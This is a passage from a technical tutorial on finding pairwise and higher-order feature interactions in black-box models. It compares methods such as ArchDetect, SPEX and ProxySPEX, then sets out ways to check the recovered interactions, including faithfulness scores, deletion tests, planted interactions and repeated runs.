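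The coding would not matter without a penalty, because single and pair terms can produce the same predictions in either version. The penalty favours whichever description has fewer and smaller coefficients, and some rules are short in one coding and long in the other:

| Rule on $k$ features | Terms in 0/1 coding | Terms in −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | $2^k$ |
| OR | $2^k - 1$ | $2^k$ |
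| Parity, with outputs −1 and 1 | $2^k$ | 1 |

The terms in the middle column are called Möbius coefficients, and those in the last column, which use −1/+1 coding, are called Fourier coefficients. An AND of five features has a single Möbius coefficient of size 1 but 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32, ten of which belong to pairs. A lasso may drop all 32. An analyst who expects OR rules can code removed features as 1, which reduces an OR to a constant and one product.

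The Möbius form is easier to read than the Fourier form but more sensitive to noise. A Möbius coefficient of order five adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs grow by a factor of 5.7. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, which shrinks the errors. *Learning to Understand* (2024), an earlier paper from Kang's group, proposed a search for sparse Möbius coefficients. It proves that $K$ terms placed at random among $n$ features can be recovered exactly with on the order of $Kn$ queries. Kang and colleagues later reported that the algorithm fails in practice because of noise, and switched to Fourier terms.

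They also found that a lasso on Fourier terms usually predicts unseen masks better than the regressions behind Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, which use 0/1 products. Part of this gain may come from the lasso penalty rather than the Fourier terms, since their Faith-Banzhaf fits used ridge. They recommend solving the lasso directly when there are few enough candidate terms to list. With 100 features and interactions limited to pairs, there are 5,051 columns, which standard software can handle easily.

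### Screening features first

It takes less computation to fit single-feature terms first, keep the features with the largest scores, and fit pairs only among those. Going from 100 features to the top 20 leaves 190 pairs and 211 coefficients in total. This relies on hierarchy, the assumption that features in important interactions also have important effects of their own.

Statisticians have long had a version of this rule. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) distinguishes strong hierarchy, where a pair may enter the model only if both of its single terms are in it, from weak hierarchy, where one is enough. One argument for the rule is that a variable's zero point is usually arbitrary. If a model has a product but no single terms, changing a variable's zero point, for example by converting temperature from Celsius to kelvin, introduces single terms.

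That argument is weaker for masks, because 0 has a definite meaning in a mask (the feature is gone). An AND of two features has no single terms in 0/1 coding, so it violates even weak hierarchy, but in −1/+1 coding it has both single terms. The review example instead satisfies strong hierarchy in 0/1 coding, where "not" and "bad" have coefficients of −1 and −3, but only weak hierarchy in −1/+1 coding, where the coefficient of "bad" is zero. Whether the assumption behind a hierarchical search holds therefore depends on both the model and the coding.

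Bien and colleagues built the rule into the lasso by limiting the total size of a feature's interactions to the size of its single effect. Where the limit applies, the method penalizes the interactions more and the single effect less. Because it fits all terms at once, a strong interaction can bring its features' single effects into the model. *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery* (2026) notes that extending the method to interactions among more than two features requires extra groups and constraints and makes it much harder to implement.

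They compared it with an ordinary lasso on all pairs and with a stepwise search that considers a pair only after both of its features have entered the model. Each simulated dataset had 100 observations and 30 features, which make 435 candidate pairs.

- When the planted interactions followed the hierarchy, both hierarchical methods predicted best.
- When the planted interactions involved only variables without effects of their own, the hierarchical lasso still predicted well, because it found the single effects that made up most of the signal. The ordinary lasso found more of the correct pairs.
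- When there were only interactions, the ordinary lasso was better at both tasks.

In the last two cases, the stepwise search did about as badly as a model without interactions. Screening features by their individual scores has the same weakness, since it chooses the features before testing any pair. The second case also shows why a good fit is poor evidence that a search has found the right pairs.

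### ArchDetect: testing every pair in two contexts

An analyst who can afford a few queries per pair can avoid both assumptions. In 2020, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, introduced ArchDetect, the detection half of a method called Archipelago. For each pair, it computes the second difference with all other features present and again with all of them removed, and averages the squares:

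$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\big)^2 + \big(\Delta_{ij}v(\emptyset)\big)^2\Big].$$

The pairs share most of their queries. For 100 features, the method needs 10,102 queries in total: the full and empty inputs, 200 masks that keep only one feature or remove only one, and 9,900 that keep only two or remove only two.

Each context can reveal interactions that are absent in the other. An OR of three features shows an interaction only in the empty input, and an AND of four features shows one only in the full input. Squaring the second differences prevents a positive and a negative one from cancelling, but it also removes their signs, so the analyst should keep the two original values.

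ArchDetect assumes that no larger joint effect depends on a mixture of kept and removed features. The majority rule from the discussion of indices violates this assumption. If a model outputs 1 when at least three of five features are present, every second difference is zero for both the empty and full inputs, so ArchDetect finds no interactions.

On four artificial functions of 40 features, ArchDetect ranked every interacting pair above every other pair. On a function with two ANDs of 20 features each, the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance and Shapley-Taylor barely better. Both probably had too few samples, because the exact indices would give every interacting pair a small positive score and every other pair zero. Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to suit the two contexts, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well ArchDetect works on real models.

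Their test on a language model and an image classifier is more informative. The full and empty contexts gave quite different lists of top pairs, and adding random contexts to these two changed the combined list little. Some of this stability comes from the averaging itself, because each added context has a smaller share.

Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, so that "a with b" and "b with c" become one group of three, and scores the group by the output when only that group is present. Among the top and bottom tenth of each method's scores, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human sentiment labels, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor, which Tsang and colleagues ran only on pairs. The comparison is hardly fair, because a second difference measures how far the joint effect of two words departs from the sum of their separate effects, not how favourable they are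 together. Merging also loses information. A model that computes $z_1z_2 + z_2z_3$ has two separate pairs and no three-way effect, yet Archipelago puts all three features in one group. With a low enough threshold, most of the input can become one group.

### SPEX: decoding interactions from designed masks

For 1,000 features, ArchDetect would need about a million queries. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids testing pairs one by one. It chooses masks so that each query carries information about many interactions, then separates them with methods from digital communication. The search looks for large Fourier coefficients of any order:

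1. **Group the coefficients.** SPEX queries 256 masks built from eight random patterns. A transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every Fourier coefficient of the model contributes to exactly one of them. If 100 coefficients are large, about two thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum.

2. **Flip features to identify the members.** SPEX repeats the 256 queries after switching a chosen set of features from kept to removed and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of its features. The pattern of sign changes over many sets therefore shows which features belong to the interaction.

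3. **Correct the errors.** Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and make some signs wrong. SPEX takes its flipping sets from a BCH code, a type of code that lets a receiver repair a damaged message. At the setting in the experiments, basic decoding is certain to work if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the interaction is at most five, so a pair can survive three wrong signs.

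4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX does all this with three independent groupings. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from its sum in each grouping. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, which SPEX can then decode.

Step 3 needs a code because numbering the features in binary is not enough to identify a pair. If each flipping set contained the features with a 1 in a certain binary position, seven sets would identify any single feature among 100. For a pair, they would show only the positions where the two numbers differ, and many pairs differ in the same positions. For 100 features, the BCH code uses 40 sets, which together with the unflipped masks gives $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ queries.

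| Method | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients in a full pairwise regression | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| Queries for ArchDetect | 10,102 | 1,001,002 |
| Queries for SPEX | 31,488 | 43,008 |

At 100 features, SPEX needs more model queries than ArchDetect, but it uses the same queries to search for larger interactions too, covering all 79 million sets of up to five features. At 1,000 features, it needs fewer queries than ArchDetect even for pairs.

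Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The black boxes were DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the questions. The features were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 unseen masks per input, with Faith-Banzhaf scores as the pairwise surrogate.

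| Dataset and number of features | LIME | Pairwise surrogate | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Where a full pairwise fit was feasible, it usually captured most of the gain over LIME, with the short HotpotQA inputs as the main exception. Kang and colleagues did not run the pairwise surrogate on inputs of 64 features or more because it required too much computation, so the comparison doesn't show how a lasso restricted to pairs would have done there.

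Annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX's ten strongest interactions overlapped more with the marked sentences than those from third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list. They can confirm that SPEX picked relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as the interactions describe. They also don't show which sentences the model used, since a model may answer from others.

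### ProxySPEX: letting boosted trees do the search

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are too many for a large model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces SPEX's designed masks with random ones and its decoder with boosted trees. It draws masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, fits the trees to the outputs, converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. It then re-estimates those coefficients by regression if this lowers the cross-validation error. Because the masks are ordinary random ones, an analyst can reuse queries made for another method, which SPEX does not allow.

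The trees are useful because they build interactions one feature at a time. A tree splits on one feature, then splits each branch on another, so it finds a pair easily if one of the two features already matters by itself. To test whether language models have this structure, Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each set. The direct subset rate is the average share of the resulting smaller sets whose coefficients are also among the $k$ largest.

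The review example has four non-zero coefficients: the constant, "funny", "not", and the pair of "not" and "bad". The two single words each score 1 because they lead back to the constant, and the constant scores 1 by convention. The pair scores 1/2 because "not" is on the list and "bad" isn't. The rate is $3.5/4$, or about 88%.

On 20 inputs each from film reviews and captioned images, the rate stayed above 80% for every $k$ that Butler and colleagues plotted. This supports the method, but the rate somewhat overstates how well the hierarchy holds. Every single-feature term scores 1 whenever the constant is on the list, so a list of mostly single-feature terms has a high rate regardless of its interactions. The coefficients also came from SPEX runs that reached an $R^2$ above 0.9, and SPEX might not fit inputs with a less tidy structure as well. A stricter measure, which requires every subset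 of an interaction to be on the list, fell as $k$ grew but remained high.

The main comparison covered four datasets:

| Task | Features per input | Inputs | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 | Llama |
| Captioned images | 60–85 patches and words | 50 | CLIP |

(The paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and its appendix one with 3 billion.)

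Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ features, which is 1,329 to 5,315 for 100 features. They call this range a heuristic, derived from compressed sensing by assuming that the number of important terms grows in proportion to $n$. ProxySPEX beat the lasso at all these mask counts, while SPEX became competitive with it only at the larger ones. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries. Running time fell less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set.

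The lasso in these comparisons had only single-feature terms. Including all pairs would have been feasible, since a pairwise lasso for an image with 85 features has 3,656 coefficients. That comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the trees. ProxySHAP has since estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX, partly because ProxySPEX discards small Fourier coefficients.

Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX in two applications. In the first, they treated 96 attention heads of a language model as features and used 5,000 random subsets to choose which heads to remove. On exam questions held back from the search, the model was more accurate with ProxySPEX's choice than with the lasso's or the best of 5,000 random subsets. In the second, they used the results of 300,000 retrained models to search for interactions among an image classifier's 50,000 training images,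 which form 1.25 billion pairs. ProxySPEX often identified near-duplicates as redundant. Butler and colleagues judged these results by eye and note that one supposedly synergistic pair consisted of redundant bird pictures.

### How a sparse search fails

**A hierarchical search is likely to miss an XOR pair.** Both features score zero when masks keep each feature with probability 1/2, so screening drops them. A boosted tree gains nothing from splitting on either feature first, so it finds the pair only if it splits on one of them by chance. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem with artificial functions made of ten five-feature parities, on which the trees did poorly.

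When the search misses a pair, the error on unseen masks stops falling as the analyst adds queries. This can be easy to overlook because the remaining error may be small. If eight other features each add 1 to the output, a missed XOR pair leaves only 11% of the variance unexplained. A lasso on all pairs in −1/+1 coding is a good test, because XOR is a single pairwise term in that coding. The analyst can also draw new masks that keep each feature with probability 1/4, because the XOR features' scores are then no longer zero.

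**A lasso can drop many weak interactions at once.** Suppose that each of the 4,950 pairs has a second difference of 0.1 or −0.1, and one further interaction has a second difference of 2. A lasso with a threshold between the two sizes keeps only the strong interaction. But the weak ones together account for about twelve times as much of the variance as the strong one, so the explanation would miss most of the effect of interactions on the model's output.

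When the interactions are not sparse, $R^2$ keeps rising slowly as the analyst lowers the penalty or keeps more coefficients, and the list of selected terms grows with every new batch of masks. If there are enough masks to fit it, a ridge regression on all pairs will also predict unseen masks better than the lasso. SPEX fails more abruptly. With 1,000 large coefficients spread over 256 sums, only about 2% are alone in their sum, so the decoder has almost nothing to start from. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and a low $R^2$ with few recovered terms is a sign of this failure.

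**The lasso may replace a term with a correlated one.** If the masks keep or remove "funny" and "not" together every time, the columns for "funny" with "bad" and "not" with "bad" are identical, and no method can tell the two pairs apart. Weaker correlations are common when there are many candidate pairs. With 200 masks and 4,950 product columns, the column of a true pair will have a correlation of about 0.3 with some unrelated column by chance. Drawing mask sizes uniformly makes the problem worse because it produces correlated columns.

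*Mechanistic Tomography* constructed a case in which either of two terms explained the measured responses, although only one was real. The two terms predicted different outputs on fresh masks, so testing on those masks exposed the false one. An analyst can check for this kind of error by repeating the search on a new sample. If the search returns a different pair that fits equally well, the data were not enough to distinguish the two. Querying the model four times for each candidate pair, with the other features held fixed, will often show which is real.

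## Checking whether the recovered interactions are right

A list of interacting pairs can fail in three ways. The surrogate may predict the black box's outputs poorly, the listed pairs may not be the ones that interact in the model, or a second run may produce a different list. An explanation can have one of these problems without the others, so an analyst needs to check for each separately.

### Predicting masks that the surrogate has not seen

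To measure faithfulness, the analyst draws new masks, queries the black box on them and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \big(v(z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \big(v(z)-\bar v\big)^2},$$

where $g(z)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output on the new masks. The masks have to be new because a flexible surrogate can fit its own data perfectly and still predict nothing else. With 30 features, a surrogate with all pairs has 466 coefficients, so it can match almost any 466 outputs exactly, even random numbers.

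The score applies only to the kind of input used in the test. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 locations where the network gave the two classes nearly equal probability. Around each location, Burger drew 3,000 random points to fit a logistic regression surrogate and another 4,500 to test it.

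| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Skill, like $R^2$, measures how much the surrogate improves on a constant prediction, but here the constant is set in advance to the network's average output on the fitting points. The surrogate scores well over the whole neighbourhood because most test points lie far from the explained point. Near that point, where the explanation is supposed to apply, its error is twice as large and it improves on the constant by only about a quarter.

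The size of this gap probably doesn't carry over to other settings. Burger chose points on the boundary between the classes, and a logistic regression without product terms cannot follow a curved boundary. A pairwise surrogate might have done better there. But with any surrogate, an average over many distant inputs can hide errors near the input being explained. If masks keep each of 30 features with probability 1/2, only about four masks in a million remove three features or fewer. An $R^2$ from such masks is almost no evidence of how well the surrogate fits inputs close to the original, so an analyst who cares about those inputs should test the surrogate on them separately.

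### Insertion and deletion tests

Another common test uses the explanation to rank the features. In a deletion test, the analyst starts with the full input, removes the features from most to least important and records the model's output after each step. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats a sharp early drop in the probability of the predicted class as a sign of a good explanation. An insertion test starts with nothing and adds the features in the same order, so a good explanation should make the probability rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

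These tests evaluate how an explanation ranks features, and a ranking doesn't show the interactions that a pairwise explanation adds. For example, the two features in an AND function have equal scores, as do the two features in an OR function. Deleting the features one at a time gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0 for AND, and 1, 1 and 0 for OR, regardless of which feature is deleted first. An explanation that wrongly described AND as OR would therefore get the same test result as a correct one.

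Even for single-feature explanations, the tests may not separate good methods. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) ran a deletion test on random forests trained on wine quality and medical insurance data. On the wine data, the average fall in probability was 0.155 for SHAP, 0.148 for LIME and 0.146 for Oh's own method, compared with 0.097 for a random order. On the insurance data, the three methods changed the prediction by between \$7,971 and \$8,113, compared with \$5,075 for a random order. All three rankings did much better than chance, but the test gives little reason to prefer any of them.

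A pairwise surrogate allows a stricter deletion test, in which the analyst uses the surrogate to predict the output at every step and compares these predictions with the model's actual outputs. The predictions for AND and OR differ as soon as one of the two features is deleted.

### A high R² with the wrong pair

A surrogate can predict well on average and still be wrong about a particular pair, because one pair may contribute little to the variance of the output. When masks keep each feature with probability 1/2 and the model has only single and pairwise terms, a pair with coefficient $m$ contributes $m^2/16$ to that variance, a quarter of what a single feature with average effect $m$ contributes.

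If ten features each have an average effect of 1 and one pair has an interaction of $m = 1$, the features contribute 2.5 to the variance and the pair contributes 0.0625. The table compares four surrogates that all have the correct single-feature effects.

| Surrogate | $R^2$ | Skill relative to the linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pair, correct sign | 1 | 1 |
| No pair | 0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong pair, coefficient of 1 | 0.95 | −1 |
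| Correct pair, wrong sign | 0.90 | −3 |

A surrogate that gives the only interaction the wrong sign still has an $R^2$ of 0.90. The last column applies Burger's formula with the linear surrogate as the reference, so it is 1 minus the ratio of the pairwise surrogate's squared error to the linear surrogate's. This measure is much more sensitive to such errors because it leaves out the variance that single features explain. It needs no extra queries if the analyst has already tested both surrogates on the same masks.

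Skill relative to the linear surrogate is still an average over all the pairs. If a model has 20 equally strong interactions and the surrogate has the wrong sign for one, its skill is 0.8. To confirm a particular pair, the analyst has to measure its second difference directly. When a surrogate is fit to equally weighted masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, each pair coefficient estimates the average second difference over random sets of the other features. Measuring the second difference on 20 such sets takes 80 queries and gives an independent estimate of that average, with a standard error. If the individual values vary widely, the pair also takes part in larger joint effects, and the average may differ from the second difference at the actual input.

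### Whether the altered inputs make sense

A surrogate can be faithful on inputs that could never occur. In a second experiment, Burger altered records from a census dataset by adding normally distributed noise to five numerical columns. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations between columns. Most of them had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Both values are zero for many people, and the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. Drawing whole records from similar people produced no violations.

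When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six columns, four of them categorical, only 0.2% of the altered records broke a constraint, so the 73% figure is not typical of LIME. However, a separate check for unusual combinations flagged 36% of the altered records, compared with 10% of held-out real records.

Pairwise interaction estimates are especially prone to this problem because two of the four queries in a second difference keep one feature and replace the other, which can produce unrealistic combinations of correlated features. In breast cancer data, the average radius and average perimeter of the cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise put 66% of the altered cases in regions with very little real data, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both rates were about 7%. Burger did not compute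 interactions, so the experiment does not show how much such inputs would distort them. Still, it suggests checking the mixed inputs for any pair of strongly correlated features before interpreting their interaction.

### Testing the method on known interactions

An analyst cannot look up which pairs of features interact in a real model. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether an interaction flagged in a language model's real answers is correct. Its benchmark therefore uses real answers to generate datasets without interactions, then plants interactions of known size in them so that a method's results can be checked. Delaunay's code words in clinical notes served the same purpose.

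The analyst can run a similar test on a single explanation without new queries by picking two features that seem unrelated, adding $c\,z_iz_j$ to every recorded output and repeating the search. An ordinary regression that includes all pairs will always recover the added interaction, but a lasso, a screening step or a set of boosted trees may not. If the search misses an added interaction of size $c$, it could also have missed real ones of that size.

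Oh compared several methods on eight functions of eight features. One was purely additive. The others contained a single product, a product with a negative coefficient, two separate products, an XOR, a product of three features, a product that applies only when another feature is large, and a single product with correlated inputs. Oh explained each function directly, then a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network trained on 3,000 noisy examples of it.

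The methods included k-SII, computed from all 256 masks, and TreeSHAP interaction values. Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance, scores a pair by its second difference with every other feature held at its actual value, averaged over 200 background rows. The table shows precision for individual predictions, which is the share of true pairs among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of true pairs in the function. The last column gives the precision of Friedman's H-statistic, which ranks pairs for the whole model.

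| Model explained | k-SII | TreeSHAP interactions | Case-based | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The local methods made almost no mistakes on the true functions, so most of the remaining errors arose after training. In some of these cases the method described the model correctly, because the trained model contained small interactions that the original function lacks. For the additive function, the largest pair score was zero on the function itself but between 1% and 7% of the output's standard deviation on the trained models. An analyst could treat scores in this range with suspicion, although the range will differ for other models and data.

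Oh's method did worst on functions with several interactions, where noise from the random background rows could exceed the signal from a weak true interaction. When Oh averaged each local method's scores over 20 predictions, the true pairs always ranked highest. A pair that recurs across similar inputs is therefore more credible than one that appears in a single explanation.

The H-statistic probably falls because it divides the interaction part of two features' joint effect by the total variation of that joint effect. An interaction of size 1 alongside single effects of size 99 scores 0.01, while an interaction of 0.01 alongside single effects of 0.01 scores 0.5. Two features that the model barely uses can therefore outrank a pair that really interacts. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, tested this on boosted trees and found that the top 15 pairs included 48% of the true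 ones with the division and 88% without it.

In another test, Oh replaced the random background rows with rows similar to the case being explained, which is a form of the conditional rule. For the function with correlated inputs, this lowered the precision of the case-based method to 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for the boosted trees. These figures cover only one function, so they are not directly comparable with the averages in the table. The drop is consistent with the earlier argument that the conditional rule mixes correlation with interaction.

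All these functions had only eight features. In a larger test, Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features and counted how many appeared in the top five:

| Features | k-SII | TreeSHAP interactions | Case-based, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| 50 | 79% | 81% | 71% |
| 100 | 82% | 84% | 76% |
| 200 | – | 74% | 61% |

Even the best methods missed about one pair in five. The screening step did not cause the lower figures in the last column, because it kept all ten interacting features among its top 12 every time. It measures each feature's interaction with all the others together, ignoring the feature's separate effect, so it could find an XOR pair that a screen based on single-feature scores would drop.

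### True of the model or true of the data

A method can also miss a real interaction because the model never learned it. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) trained several neural networks on the function $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and on the harder function $x_1x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6x_7$, adding 20 irrelevant features to each. They ranked pairs of features by their average absolute second difference. On the easier function, the two true pairs ranked above all others for every network.

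The harder function has nine true pairs, three within the product of three features and six within the product of four. A network built from multiplying units recovered all nine. For each of the other networks, only three of the nine top-ranked pairs were true, probably because these networks had not learned the product of four features. Their typical error was about 0.13, and ignoring that product would cause an error of about 0.11. If so, the second differences correctly described what the networks had learned, and the true pairs were missing because of the training.

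An interaction recovered from one trained model may be a quirk of that model rather than a fact about the world. To check for this, Gao and Sun train two models with the same algorithm on separate data and measure how much of a pair's interaction pattern in one model reappears in the other. On French motor insurance data, the strongest pair in the first model was vehicle age and vehicle brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The second model reproduced only 3% of the pattern for the fifth-strongest pair, vehicle age and region.

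The procedure also requires the reproduced interaction to exceed a minimum size, because two models can share a consistent but negligible pattern. On standard test functions, it recovered 91% of the interactions that noticeably affected predictions and selected no false ones. The method describes whole models, not single predictions. If an interaction fails to replicate, an explanation of the first model may still be right, since that model may really use vehicle age and region together.

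### Running the explanation again

Repeated runs show how much of an explanation depends on random choices. For the function with two separate products, Oh explained ten predictions of a random forest ten times each, with new background rows every time.

| Method | Variation in the scores of true pairs | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 31% | 0.77 |
| Case-based | 27% | 0.86 |
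| TreeSHAP interactions | 0% | 1.00 |

The first column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average score. The second uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At a tau of 0.77, two runs give the same order for about 88% of comparisons between feature pairs. Oh computed k-SII from every mask, so its variation came entirely from the background rows. k-SII used 100 background rows, half as many as the case-based method, so the comparison does not show that k-SII is less stable for the same effort.

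TreeSHAP got a perfect score for repeatability because it is deterministic, but it was less precise than k-SII on the same kind of model. Fixing the random seed would make any method repeatable, but it would not make the explanation more accurate.

The list of top pairs changes more between runs when their scores are close. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with different samples of inputs and reference values. On concrete-strength data, where the ten leading pairs had almost equal scores, two top-ten lists typically shared about seven or eight pairs. On California house prices, where latitude and longitude stand out, they shared about nine. A ranking of near-ties will change between runs even if each score is fairly accurate, so reporting the scores with their variation is more informative than reporting the ranks.

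Most evidence on how random seeds affect explanations comes from single-feature explanations. Zhao and colleagues found very low agreement between 200 repeated LIME explanations when each used fewer than about 200 masks. With larger samples, agreement is usually high. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times and found an agreement of 0.89 for the ten most important regions, where 1 means identical rankings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) repeatedly explained 120 predictions about census data. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks and 0.944 for LIME with 5,000 samples. Pair scores are likely to vary more because they need more masks for the same precision.

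The variation between runs is also a baseline for judging other changes. Patel grouped people's ages into bins in six ways and measured how the score for age changed. With LIME, the change was larger than the difference between two ordinary runs in only two of the six. Without the repeated runs, all six would have looked like effects of the binning. An analyst who compares pair scores between two removal rules or two similar inputs needs the same baseline.

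*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also compares repeated runs with retraining. The variance between KernelSHAP explanations was 0.007 across repeated runs on the same model and 0.145 across different models. Agreement between runs therefore supports a claim about one model, but not about other models trained on the same data.

### Fidelity can stay the same while the coefficients change

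Faithfulness scores are a poor substitute for repeated runs. In a third experiment, Burger used LIME's regression to explain 250 predictions of a random forest and varied only the sampling method. The baseline drew whole records from the neighbourhood of each case, and three variants shuffled some or all of the columns separately.

| Samples | Squared error on real neighbours | Predictions with a different top feature |
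|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0064 | – |
| New draw of the same kind | 0.0064 | 8% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 16% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90% |

Shuffling every column changed the top feature in a fifth of the explanations but barely affected the error. LIME's own sampler changed both the top feature and the error, but it also draws from a much wider region, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Patel also found that explanations could change with little change in fit. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even for a coarse grouping that moved the age score three times as far as an ordinary rerun did.

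Burger points out that when a model contains interactions, different linear surrogates can describe different aspects of it equally well. Adding product terms removes this ambiguity if the model has no joint effects of three or more features and the terms can be distinguished in the samples. When two product columns are highly correlated, their coefficients are ambiguous in the same way as Burger's single-feature coefficients, because the regression can shift weight from one column to the other with little effect on the error.

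The neighbourhood width should also be checked. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes LIME's kernel width as hard to choose, particularly with many features. Refitting at several widths can reveal larger joint effects, as described earlier. Rerunning at one width does not test the choice, because every run shares it.

### Intervals from Bayesian versions of LIME

An analyst can estimate an explanation's uncertainty from a single run instead of rerunning it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, replaced the regressions in LIME and KernelSHAP with Bayesian ones, which return a range of plausible values for each score. They computed 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked whether these contained the scores computed from 10,000 samples. Across 13 groups of inputs, the intervals contained those scores 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to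 98% for KernelSHAP.

Those results assume that the analyst can query the model freely. When *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) restricted the Bayesian version of LIME to a fixed dataset, the method's intervals contained the right value less than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide.

Slack and colleagues also use a small first sample to predict how many queries it will take to get an interval of a given width. The same method works for pairs, with the variance formulas given earlier. If masks keep each feature with probability 1/2 and the surrogate's typical error is 0.1, a 95% interval of ±0.05 takes about 61 masks for a single effect and 246 for a pair, provided that is enough masks to determine all the coefficients.

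These intervals measure sampling noise and don't account for errors in the surrogate's form. Slack and colleagues treated the scores from the best linear fit as "true", but that fit can misrepresent the model. For an XOR of two features, a linear surrogate fitted to 5,000 masks would give each feature a score of about 0 with an interval of ±0.03, even though changing either feature always changes the output.

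Pair scores have the same limitation. In the earlier example, where a third word weakens the interaction between "not" and "bad", the second difference is 6 without that word and 2 with it. A pairwise surrogate would converge on their average, 4, and with 5,000 masks its interval would be about ±0.06. That interval would be correct for the average but would contain neither 6 nor 2. *iLOCO* (2025) develops confidence intervals specifically for feature interactions and is, according to the paper, the first known method to do so.

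Zhao and colleagues' method, BayLIME, uses Bayesian regression to combine new samples with prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs. In the simplest case, each score is a weighted average of the prior value and the value estimated from the samples. If the prior counts as much as 200 samples and the analyst draws 100 new ones, the prior value gets two thirds of the weight.

In BayLIME, an informative prior made explanations more repeatable and less sensitive to the kernel width, because the prior stays the same from run to run. Without one, BayLIME was no more stable than ordinary LIME. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Developers can also build models for which explanations based on altered inputs are stable but misleading.

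### Acceptance checklist

Burger argues that no single threshold suits every application, so the analyst should choose the tolerances before looking at the results.

1. **Inspect the altered inputs.** Look for impossible values, and check the mixed inputs for any reported pair of correlated features.
2. **Compare surrogates on unseen masks.** The pairwise surrogate should have a clearly smaller error than the linear one, including on masks that remove only a few features.
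3. **Query each reported pair directly.** Measure its second difference in the full input and in about 20 random contexts, and compare the average with the reported score.
4. **Plant a known pair.** Add a product term of the smallest size that matters to the recorded outputs, and confirm that the search finds it.
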